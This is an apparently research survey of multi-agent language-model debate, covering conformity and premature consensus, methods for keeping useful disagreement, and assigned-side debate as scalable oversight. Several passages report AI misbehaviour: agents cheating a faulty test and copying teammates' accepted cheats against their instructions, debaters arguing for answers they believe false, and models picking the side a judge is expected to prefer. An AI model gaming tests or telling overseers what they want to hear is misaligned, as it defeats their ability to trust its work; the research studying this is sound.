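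The collapse rate also counts debates that end without agreement, so it measures more than premature consensus. An agent that defends the right answer through all five rounds against an opponent that never concedes adds as much to the rate as one that gives in. When a judge decides every debate, the rate measures only how often the judge chooses wrongly. Adding a judge to the two-agent Qwen debates on CommonsenseQA lowered the rate from 82% to 41%, but some of that drop may come from resolving stalemates. With three Qwen agents, adding a judge raised the rate from 43% to 50%.

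A high collapse rate can also apply to only a small part of a test. In the two-agent debates on MMLU-Pro, the collapse rate was a little over 60%, but these failures made up only about 10% of all questions. This implies that only about one question in six started with a disagreement in which one agent was right.

To find out why agents gave up correct answers, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score each agent from 0 to 100 for echoing others without reasoning independently. Across the team set-ups on CommonsenseQA, these scores had a correlation of 0.90 with how often agents abandoned correct answers. This is weaker evidence for sycophancy than the size of the correlation suggests, because the scoring instructions list changing a response to match other agents as a sign of sycophancy. An agent that drops a correct answer for a peer's wrong one is therefore likely to score high whatever its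 reason for switching. The scores also rose over the rounds, and Yao and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three.

### Switching from right to wrong

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared debate with an immediate vote. They tested ten groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group debated for two rounds, and the results are averages over five samples of 100 questions.

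On CommonsenseQA, all ten groups did worse after debating, by 0.8 to 8 points. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, seven of the ten did worse. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, was in the group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that GSM-Hard is based on, six groups improved and four declined. Many of the changes are no larger than the uncertainty in the averages, but the decline of all ten groups on CommonsenseQA is hard to attribute to chance.

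Wynn and colleagues found that agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This is partly because many answers were right to begin with, as in Qwen's debates on MMLU-Hard. Agents were less likely to abandon a correct answer the more peers shared it, though the size of this effect varied considerably between models and tasks.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied the same pressure with logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents had to work out each player's role from the players' statements. Most debates had three agents, who discussed one player at a time and then revised their solutions.

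An agent that began a round in a correct majority was still correct afterward more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%.

An agent that always copied the majority would score 100% when the majority was correct and 0% when it was wrong, and Flash-Lite came close to both scores. The two stronger models were just as reliable when the majority was correct, but they departed from a wrong majority about a third of the time. They must have been responding to more than the number of agents on each side, either their peers' reasons or their own further work on the puzzle.

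Despite this pressure, the share of four-player puzzles that the group solved completely rose from 17% to 69% after debate, and the share for eight-player puzzles rose from 3% to 36%. However, Wu and colleagues had no control in which agents revised alone, and Bertalanič and Fortuna's results show how much revision alone can achieve. A supervisor model such as GPT-5 also settled any ties, but this cannot account for the whole improvement, because individual agents' accuracy on four-player puzzles also rose, from 35% to 77%.

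### Peer influence on 2026 models

Qian's opinion debates showed that newer models do not always conform to their peers. But two sets of experiments from 2026 found strong group effects in settings unlike ordinary debate.

In one test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favored the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that should have settled the choice in favor of the better one. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

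These groups did not necessarily give up a correct answer, since the agents may all have started with wrong ones. A group could fail because an agent never mentioned its decisive fact, or because the agent mentioned it but stopped raising it once the others agreed. For a supervisor, the result is much the same as premature consensus, because the group reports agreement on an answer that its members together had enough information to reject.

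*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents copy rule-breaking. The agents worked on programming problems that included one faulty test, which any correct program would fail. Their instructions were not to write code that tricked the test, and to report any task they could not complete. Teams shared a record of earlier submissions, labeled to show which ones the system had accepted.

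Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. In another experiment with the same model, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

Vaid suggests that agents copied the cheat because the accepted label acted as permission, or because the record gave them a method for passing a test they could not otherwise pass. In one comparison, all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Most of the copying therefore did not depend on a peer. The experiments show that agents can copy bad work from a shared record, but they are weaker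 evidence about whether an agent would give up a correct answer in an argument.

### Why agents give way

Bertalanič and Fortuna, like Yao and colleagues, attribute conformity to training from human feedback. People tend to rate agreeable replies highly, so this training may teach a model to agree with its user, and the habit may carry over to other agents. The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies compares a model before and after the training. In Yao and colleagues' tests, prompts that made every debater highly agreeable tended to lower accuracy. This shows that agreeableness can do harm, but it doesn't show what causes models to be agreeable.

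Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it. This might have helped if agents gave in mainly to be agreeable, but they switched from right to wrong answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The instruction may have been too weak to overcome a trained habit, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to answer correctly and could not tell which argument led to the right answer.

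Several findings support that explanation. On GSM-Hard, Qwen did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading its peers' work on the same problem. Agents that could recognize sound reasoning should have gained more from their peers' work. The agents' stated confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were correct. Ministral's debaters on GSM-Hard reported an average confidence of 98%, but only 14% of them were right.

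Wu and colleagues used the model DeepSeek-R1 to rate how sound the agents' arguments were. Agents that followed highly rated arguments ended up correct more than 90% of the time, while those that did not were correct less than 55% of the time for all but one model. Wu and colleagues conclude that weaker models cannot judge the quality of an argument. However, DeepSeek-R1 was given the puzzle's solution, which may have led it to rate arguments for correct answers more highly, so the ratings are not fully independent of the outcome.

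Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a wrong majority may form before any agent has conformed. In an unrelated software task, Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work exactly the same name. If shared errors were the main problem, mixing models should help, but Bertalanič and Fortuna's single run with a mixed team gave contradictory results. Five Llama and five Ministral agents together scored 62% on GSM-Hard, compared with 39% and 21% for single-model teams. On MMLU-Hard, the same mixture scored 48%, compared with Ministral's 62%.

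Switching to the majority's answer can also be reasonable. Suppose that three agents are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. The probability that a given agent is the only one that is right is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063, and the probability that it is the only one that is wrong is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. When both of the others disagree with it, they are therefore right 70% of the time. An agent that always switches in these cases will give up a correct answer in the other 30%, but it will be right more often than if it never switched. Wynn and colleagues found that isolated agents are the most likely to switch, as this reasoning would lead us to expect.

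The case for deferring to two peers who agree depends on how independent their mistakes are. If they always make the same mistakes, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one agent's answer, and the lone agent is as likely to be right as they are. Copies of one model share some mistakes but not all, so an agent that treats nine copies as nine independent sources will trust them too much.

Deference to the majority cannot explain the worst results, however, because agents that copied the initial majority would have matched the accuracy of an immediate vote. Wynn and colleagues' group of one Llama and two Mistral agents scored 12 points below such a vote, and Ministral's teams on GSM-Hard often lost correct answers that most of their agents had held. Agents in those debates were abandoning correct majorities, which suggests that judging arguments poorly, or being confused by the extra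 text, did more harm than deferring to the majority.

Making agents more stubborn would not be enough, because different tasks call for different corrections. Anthropic also tested agents that received reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied, and found that these agents needed to be more suspicious. In the group decisions with scattered facts, agents needed to take a lone dissenter more seriously. Anthropic points out that making agents generally more skeptical or more trusting would improve one result and worsen the other.

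## Methods for preserving useful disagreement

Researchers have tried to address premature consensus by changing when a debate system may act on an agreement, how agents revise their answers, what support they must give, or how the system picks a final answer. Several of these methods beat ordinary debate, but none has been shown to beat majority voting at matched compute.

### Deciding when to act on an agreement

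Many debate systems stop as soon as all the agents agree and treat the shared answer as final. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) measured how often debate ends in agreement on a wrong answer. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) answered ten-option questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro and then revised their answers three times. They disagreed at first on 1,963 of 4,158 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) all three ended up giving the same wrong answer.

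The 469 disputes may not all be cases of premature consensus, because some may have started without any correct answer. The exchanges also fixed many mistakes. The accuracy of the majority vote rose in every subject, from 68% to 80% in engineering. But the final agreement hid the models' initial disagreement, which was a useful warning of error. When the models had agreed from the start, only about 5% of questions ended in a unanimous error.

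Wang and colleagues add a rule that passes doubtful cases to a person. The rule uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers. The designer chooses how often the set must contain the right answer, such as 95% of the time.

Each model states a probability for every option, and the system averages the three models' figures. It does this first for a batch of calibration questions with known answers, and gives each question a score:

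score = 1 − average probability of the right answer.

A high score means the models assigned the correct answer a low probability. With n calibration questions and a 95% target, the system sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, as its threshold q. For a new question, it keeps every option whose average probability is at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration questions, q is the 95th-smallest score. If that score is 0.9, an option needs an average probability of at least 10% to stay in the set. If the models give 595 an average probability of 85% and 225 an average of 12%, both answers stay in the set, and the case goes to a person with this shortlist. If 225 gets only 4%, the system answers 595 without human review. If no option reaches 10%, the set is empty and the case also goes to a person.

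The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer for at least 95% of new questions, provided they come from the same mix as the calibration batch. This holds even if the models' stated probabilities are unreliable, but the sets may then be too large to be very useful. On law questions, the final threshold let in any option with an average probability of about 0.3% or more, and the average set contained seven of the ten options.

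The guarantee is an average over all questions, so it places little limit on errors among the single answers. If the system answers 60 of 1,000 questions by itself, 50 of those answers could be wrong and coverage would still be 95%, as long as the other 940 sets all contained the right answer. The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance. It does not cover checking after every round and stopping at the first single-answer set, which gives the system several chances to settle on a wrong answer.

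Wang and colleagues tested that policy without the guarantee. Across subjects, 90% to 97% of single answers reached before the last round were correct, compared with 68% to 95% of answers reached by unanimous agreement. They attribute the gain to the system refusing difficult questions, not to better reasoning. In law, the system answered only 6% of questions by itself.

The table shows how often the system would have sent a unanimous answer to a person at the end of the debate.

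| Subject | Initial disputes that ended in unanimous error | Unanimous errors sent to a person | Correct unanimous answers sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 34.8% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Engineering | 24.0% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Physics | 16.0% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 12.1% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All eight subjects | 23.9% | 81.9% | 31.9% |

The system flagged nearly all answers in law, whether right or wrong. In mathematics, it missed most errors because the models were already right about 94% of the time, and a 95% target allows almost as many mistakes as they were making.

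Simpler rules did about as well, although they lack the conformal method's guarantee and shortlist. A rule of acting only when the leading answer had an average probability of at least 95% flagged 79% of the unanimous errors and 27% of the correct answers. Based on the paper's counts, sending a person every question that the models disagreed on at first would have caught 80% of the unanimous errors without any debate, but it would also have sent them about 40% of the questions that ended in correct agreement.

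### Giving better answers more influence

People can review only a limited number of cases, so other researchers try to make the debate itself more reliable. Zhu and colleagues first make the initial answers more varied by generating ten candidates and picking five for the debate, preferring answers that differ from those already picked. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates that began with at least one correct answer from 79% to 91%.

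Selecting varied first answers for a debate provably improves the final result if success becomes more likely as the number of distinct answers grows. That condition can fail when most candidates are already right. If six of ten candidates give the correct answer, 595, and the other four each give a different wrong answer, the selected five contain each answer once, and 595 loses its lead. In tests on the full MMLU benchmark, debate with varied first answers scored about two points below a plain vote for both Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of school science questions, it raised Llama's score from 83% to 88%.

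Their other method has agents report a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. In Choi and colleagues' counting model, the update then becomes

new weight for answer k = old weight for answer k + total confidence of the agents that answered k.

Suppose three agents answer 225 with a confidence of 3, and two answer 595 with a confidence of 8. 225 wins an ordinary count by three to two, but 595 wins the count weighted by confidence, 16 to 9. Zhu and colleagues prove that with this weighting, the expected belief in the right answer rises, provided that right answers receive a larger share of the total confidence than their share of the answers. If every agent reports the same confidence, the result is the same as an ordinary count. If wrong answers come with more confidence, the group moves toward them.

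Untrained models barely meet this condition. When Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen on hard questions, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They raised this to 75% with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. They then trained the models to use one another's confidence in debate, but during this training the models stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and wrote only a final answer. The researchers therefore rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical," which encourages models to appear to engage with their peers' reasoning, and perhaps to engage with it somewhat.

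Debate that combined varied first answers with trained confidence beat a five-answer vote on all eight tests for both models, by 0.2 to 7 points. Models trained to combine answers did better in 15 of 16 comparisons when they were also rewarded for accurate confidence, so training in general does not explain the whole gain.

### Training models on their own disagreements

*Learning from Self-Debate* uses Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning to train a model to compare solutions themselves, rather than confidence, which only summarizes how good an answer seems. The model attempts a mathematics problem eight times. The method picks two of the attempts, usually one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model reads both in random order, criticizes the points where they conflict, and writes a new solution. It earns a reward for each correct answer, both in the first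 attempts and after the comparison.

The paper explains the aim by adding a term to the counting model for each agent's private critique, meaning its own assessment of what it has read. If A is an agent's total weight and C is the weight that it adds in a round, then

expected new belief = old belief + δ / (A + C).

δ measures how much the critique favors the right answer beyond what the agent already believed. If δ is zero, the result is Choi and colleagues' martingale. Training is meant to make δ positive. Even if it does, each further round helps less because A keeps growing. The agents' answers also become more alike. By the paper's formula, five voters whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent voters.

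The main tests used five agents, one round of debate and four sets of competition-style mathematics problems. After self-debate training of Qwen3-8B, a vote on the agents' first answers averaged 56.7% accuracy, and debate raised this to 61.6%. After training on the same problems without debate, the vote averaged 54.2%, and debate lowered it to 53.6%. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, agents trained through self-debate corrected more wrong answers on all four problem sets and abandoned fewer right ones on three. A shorter run of self-debate training used less computation than training without debate but still produced better debates, so extra computation does not fully explain the improvement.

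The training relies on problems with checkable answers, and the debate skill carried over only weakly to other subjects. On four tests covering common sense, medicine and human preferences, the trained Qwen model averaged 73.6% by voting and 73.8% by debating.

### Requiring a ground for each claim

Agents that agree on an answer may have incompatible reasons for it, and a vote would still count them as in full agreement. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes three agents that all recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat, but each gives a different account of how it works, and the accounts cannot all be true.

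Wang and Yang tested a format that makes such conflicts easier to see. At each step of its reasoning, an agent must pair a claim with a ground (a specific medical fact, mechanism or guideline). After reading its peers' replies, it must agree with, disagree with or extend particular claims, and it must give a ground for any disagreement. They instruct agents to change their answer only when they find a factual error in their own reasoning or a peer offers a more convincing ground. The format needs no extra model calls and lengthens replies by about 9%.

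In the main experiment, three copies of Qwen2.5-72B answered 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with one round of debate. To compare the reasoning of agents that chose the same answer, Wang and Yang matched each step in one explanation with the closest step in the other and measured their similarity in meaning. Ordinary debate lowered the average similarity from 0.80 to 0.79. Debate with grounds raised it from 0.84 to 0.91, and removing the format's labels before measuring made little difference.

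Agents can also become more alike by copying each other, so more similar reasoning is not necessarily better. Majority accuracy was 83.8% for independent answers, 84.2% after ordinary debate and 81.4% after debate with grounds, and none of these differences is statistically significant. On a second medical test, independent agents' reasoning covered 89% of the steps in expert explanations, compared with 80% after ordinary debate and 86% after debate with grounds. Debate with grounds therefore recovered much of the coverage lost in ordinary debate, but it did not improve on independent agents.

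The paper also shows that debate can reduce agreement. On the licensing questions, the share without a majority answer rose from 0.4% before ordinary debate to 15.2% afterward. After debate with grounds, it was 0.4%. Bertalanič and Fortuna's Ministral agents likewise agreed less after reading their peers' responses than after working alone.

However, the 15.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy. If 76 of the 500 questions had no majority answer and counted as wrong, ordinary debate must have been right on 421 of the other 424, which is implausible for a group that scored about 84% without debate. The count may include questions on which agents chose the same answer but gave no reasoning to compare, since the ordinary debate prompt asked for an answer in a set format and did not ask for the reasoning again.

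Grounds may still be useful to a supervisor. Among agents that agreed, direct contradictions made up 9.8% of matched steps with grounds and 3.5% after ordinary debate. Wang and Yang think explicit claims expose conflicts that vague prose would hide, although the figure for ordinary debate may be low partly because it leaves out the unresolved questions. A supervisor who sees two agents cite conflicting facts for the same answer has a reason to look closer, even if the vote was unanimous.

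### Choosing an answer from the whole debate

*FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) scores answers over the whole debate rather than taking a vote on the last round, so a correct answer still counts if the agent that gave it later gives in. Each agent's first answer gets 20 points. If the agent keeps it, the answer gets another 10 points after the first exchange and about 7 after the second. If the agent switches, the new answer gains points and the old one loses them. Later rounds carry less weight because agents have had more time to influence one another. The answer with the most points becomes the final answer.

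Agents often abandon correct answers, so treating a switch as a sign of progress is risky. Cui and colleagues therefore combine the scoring with a prompt that presents some peers as possible adversaries and tells agents to switch only if their own answer is clearly wrong. They tested the two changes separately and together, with one exchange between agents, and averaged the results over eight sets of questions.

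| | Vote on the last round | Score over the whole debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate prompt | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Prompt that warns against conforming | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Most of the gain came from the scoring. However, the groups were unusual in combining a small, older model, Qwen1.5-7B, with a much stronger one. Most groups had four agents, so votes could tie, and part of the scoring method's advantage may come from breaking ties sensibly. On logic and knowledge questions, the warning made results worse than scoring with the ordinary prompt. Cui and colleagues suggest that models without the relevant knowledge switch answers roughly at random when discouraged from following the group.

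*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the final vote by default but overturns it in selected cases. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions, and the final vote was two to one on 686. The lone dissenter was right in 175 of those cases, or about one in four, so siding with every dissenter would do far more harm than good.

A small classifier decides which majority votes to overturn. Its inputs are 22 features of each debate, including how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the dissenter introduced new arguments, and how GPT-4o rated each side's logic. The classifier is trained on debates with known answers. It estimates the probability that the dissenter is right and reverses the vote when this probability passes a threshold.

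The classifier overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly. The net gain of 30 questions raised accuracy from 74.3% to about 76%. When GPT-4o read the full debates and made the decision instead, it made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones, so accuracy fell below that of the majority vote. The classifier did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were correct. He and colleagues think this is because a dissenter who points out an arithmetic error leaves a clear trace in the debate.

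These results probably overstate the benefit. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each of six datasets, then measured the gain on the same predictions they had used to choose the thresholds. With the best single threshold for all six, the gain fell from 1.7 points to 1.1. The method also needs debates with known answers, which may not exist for the questions people most need help supervising.

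### Comparison with a larger vote

The table shows how many responses each method used per question in its main test, and what the researchers compared it with.

| Method | Responses | Compared with | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied first answers and trained confidence | 30 | Vote on independent answers | 5 |
| Self-debate training | 10 | Vote on the first answers | 5 |
| Grounds for each claim | 6 | Vote on independent answers | 3 |
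| Scoring the whole debate | 6 or 8 | Vote after ordinary debate | 6 or 8 |
| Overturning selected majorities | 9, plus GPT-4o's ratings | Vote after the same debate | 9 |
| Conformal sets | Up to 12 | Acting on unanimous agreement | Up to 12 |

The two methods that beat a vote on independent answers used at least twice as many responses as the vote. Requiring agents to give grounds did not improve on the vote even with the extra responses. The main tests of the other three methods compared them only with other ways of ending a debate, so their gains could disappear against a vote that used the same number of responses.

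Some results suggest that using the extra calls for more independent work could achieve as much. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, the trained Qwen3-8B model averaged 61.6% when five agents debated, but 65.0% in a vote without debate. The vote used 32 answers on three of the tests and four on the other, and some of the settings differed, so this is not a matched comparison either. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 revised its own answers three times without seeing the other models' answers. It came within 2.5 points of the full debate in every subject, with a third of the calls.

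Debate helped the conformal system answer more questions without a person. In physics, the models' first answers produced a single-answer set for 48% of questions, and 87% had reached one by the end of the debate. Comparing these results with sets built from twelve independent answers would show whether the increase came from the discussion or from the additional model calls.

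## Debaters assigned opposing answers before a judge

Two debaters that must defend opposing answers to the end cannot reach premature consensus. A judge decides between them, so the outcome depends on whether the debate helps the judge see which side is right. Experiments since 2024 show a clear benefit when the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. When everyone has the same information, AI judges gain little on average and sometimes do worse. In a 2026 experiment, human judges improved but ended only slightly above chance.

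### Why designers fix the sides

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues forbid debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statements. This prevents a model trained to be agreeable from adopting its opponent's answer, and ensures that the judge always hears a case against the answer it is inclined to accept. A debater could still evade the rule by rewording its statement until it means much the same as its opponent's. To prevent this, each debater must also argue from an assigned general belief about the topic, with one debater given a true belief and the other a false one.

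Fixed sides also make experiments easier to interpret. A capable model that chose its own answer would usually be right, so a judge could score well by trusting it blindly. If a consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always trusted it would be right only half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add in *Confirmation bias* that this arrangement gives researchers equal statistical power to study cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

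One drawback of assigning sides is that a debater may have to argue for an answer it would otherwise call false. Developers have trained most current models to be honest, so this debater may lie badly, which makes the truthful side look stronger than it would against a skilled liar. Assigned sides can also discourage useful reasoning. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) gives the example of a mathematical statement that only a long calculation can settle. A debater that receives its side in advance has little reason to show the calculation, because half the time the result will favor the opponent.

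### Debates about a hidden text

In early experiments, one or two turns of debate between people did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues then found that debate helped when skilled people argued about a story hidden from the judge, but not when GPT-4 debated instead. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between AI models helped on similar questions.

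Their debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, then spent three rounds defending opposing answers to a question about it. The judge saw the arguments but not the story, and a tool marked which quotations appeared in it. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

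| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% |

The last human figure comes from the dataset's makers, and Khan and colleagues expect that people who had read the story would score higher on the questions selected for their study. Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read a finished transcript. Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. In the debates without questions, 65% of verdicts had a confidence of at least 75%, and 94% of those were right. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the truthful debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

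Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters help or mislead the judge. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters and summarized it with Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If two debaters have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Judges were therefore more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive. Consultancy had the opposite pattern, because selecting for persuasive arguments helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' training had already made them good at defending true answers, which left more room for improvement in defending false ones.

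These results rely on the checked quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to a text, whereas a future system might reason better or know more than its judge. It could not convey those advantages by quoting a document.

### When the judge has the same information

Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 on nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In five others, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the debaters and the judge saw the same text. The ninth used questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and up to four models served as judges. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone.

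| Judge | Hidden article | Same text for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it had little to learn from the debaters. The two judges between them in strength are the best stand-ins for a weaker supervisor, and they gained little or nothing from debate when they had the same information as the debaters. Even on the hidden-article tasks, all the judges did better when they could read the article themselves.

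Other parts of the original proposal also had little effect. Judges were about as accurate after one turn as after three, and showing them the most persuasive of four candidate arguments did not help. Defending the truth gave more persuasive debaters a larger advantage only on the hidden-article tasks. One possible reason is that developers train and test models mainly on answering questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar. Kenton and colleagues suggest training models to judge debates.

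Neither 2024 study trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts, a step that Kenton and colleagues took in their 2026 work on reward hacking.

### Letting the model choose its side

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 tests, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that such a result shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

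Open consultancy, where the consultant argues for its own answer, avoids this problem. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would choose, and its opponent has to defend the other. For this comparison, Kenton and colleagues sorted their existing transcripts by whether the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The model's direct answer was right 88% of the time on hidden-article tasks, 84% on tasks with equal information and 71% on questions about images.

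Judges in open consultancy did well when the consultant was right and badly when it was wrong. In open debate, they noticed wrong choices much more often but rejected more right ones. Judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy on the hidden-article tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both methods, and weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

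The less accurate method can still be better for training, because the kind of error matters too. Suppose a model's chosen answer is right 85% of the time. A judge that always accepts it is also right 85% of the time, but it rewards wrong answers as much as right ones, so training doesn't favor right answers. A judge that accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones is right only 77% of the time, but training does favor right answers because it rewards them twice as often as wrong ones.

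Roger argues that open consultancy can give such a reason if developers train the consultant to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are easier to defend, the trained model should learn to choose them, even if it would otherwise deceive. Roger gave this method a 70% chance of beating debate on hidden-story questions. Kenton and colleagues did not train their consultant this way, so their version does not test the prediction.

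A reply to Roger's post objects that an argument's persuasiveness depends on the procedure. A judge who knows little mathematics might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational and, on another occasion, a plausible argument that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge must compare the two arguments and can accept only one. Another reply defends the even split because judges may stop paying attention once a consultant proves mostly reliable, and because concentrating supervision on likely errors would bring the share of wrong answers back toward half.

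Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reject both versions of consultancy as baselines, since results from the open version depend on today's models usually telling the truth. They propose to measure how much a procedure rewards honesty:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the AI argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the AI argues for that one. If these are 80% and 60%, the score is about 0.29. A score of zero means that honesty and deception are equally likely to succeed. In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, using a squared-error version of this measure, debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than rewarding the AI for agreeing with what the judge already thought. The measure requires one agent to argue for a false answer, so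 its results depend on how well current models imitate deception.

Recchia and colleagues studied a similar choice with 192 people, who knew that the AI was usually but not always right. GPT-4 answered the questions correctly 75% of the time. Half the participants read its arguments for both answers before talking with it, and the others went straight to the conversation. Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate when the AI was wrong.

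### Arguing against a measured belief

A debater who defends a wrong answer is lying only if it believes the answer is wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, therefore measured the debaters' opinions first. They used questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas and whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

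Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and each model's most common answer counted as its belief. Carro and colleagues dropped every question on which any model gave inconsistent answers when the wording changed, which left 145 of the original 300. Each pair of models then debated both sides of every remaining question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

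All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without knowing which was which, it usually found the arguments against the belief clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues note that people who lie often tell longer and more elaborate stories, but are unsure whether the comparison applies to AI.

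The judge's own opinions might also explain the difference in persuasiveness. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, Haiku's verdicts on a given question favored the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters tend to share Haiku's opinions, as models trained on similar data may, a debater that argues for its own belief usually argues for the judge's too, so its advantage would not show that lying is difficult. Questions without a right answer also cannot show whether debate favors the truth.

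The study also found a drawback to letting debaters choose sides. When the prompt described a judge whose views conflicted with the models' beliefs, models often chose the side they expected the judge to prefer. They rarely abandoned their beliefs when the prompt did not describe the judge. Open roles may therefore bring conformity back into debate, with models conforming to the judge instead of the other debater.

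### People and AI models as judges

In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested whether debate corrects a judge's mistaken factual beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each. In one pair, about US policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that the country funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

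Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers analyzed decisions from 507 people across five experiments. Participants first chose between a true and a false general belief, such as whether anyone had developed supersonic aircraft. They then picked one of two specific statements, read the debate and picked again. The main result comes from 92 people, and the comparison with consultancy comes from another 80.

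| | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = .028, adjusted for multiple tests). Consultancy did not improve accuracy, although it raised average confidence from 57% to 73%. Debate raised confidence less, from 58% to 68%.

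The debate group started low partly because the researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal and wrote the false statements to sound plausible. Starting below 50% left more errors to correct, but this does not explain the whole gain. Debate corrected 35% of the people who began wrong and misled 11% of those who began right. At those rates, a group that started at 50% would have reached about 62%. Consultancy changed the minds of 41% of those who began wrong and 44% of those who began right, much as if people were following whichever side they heard.

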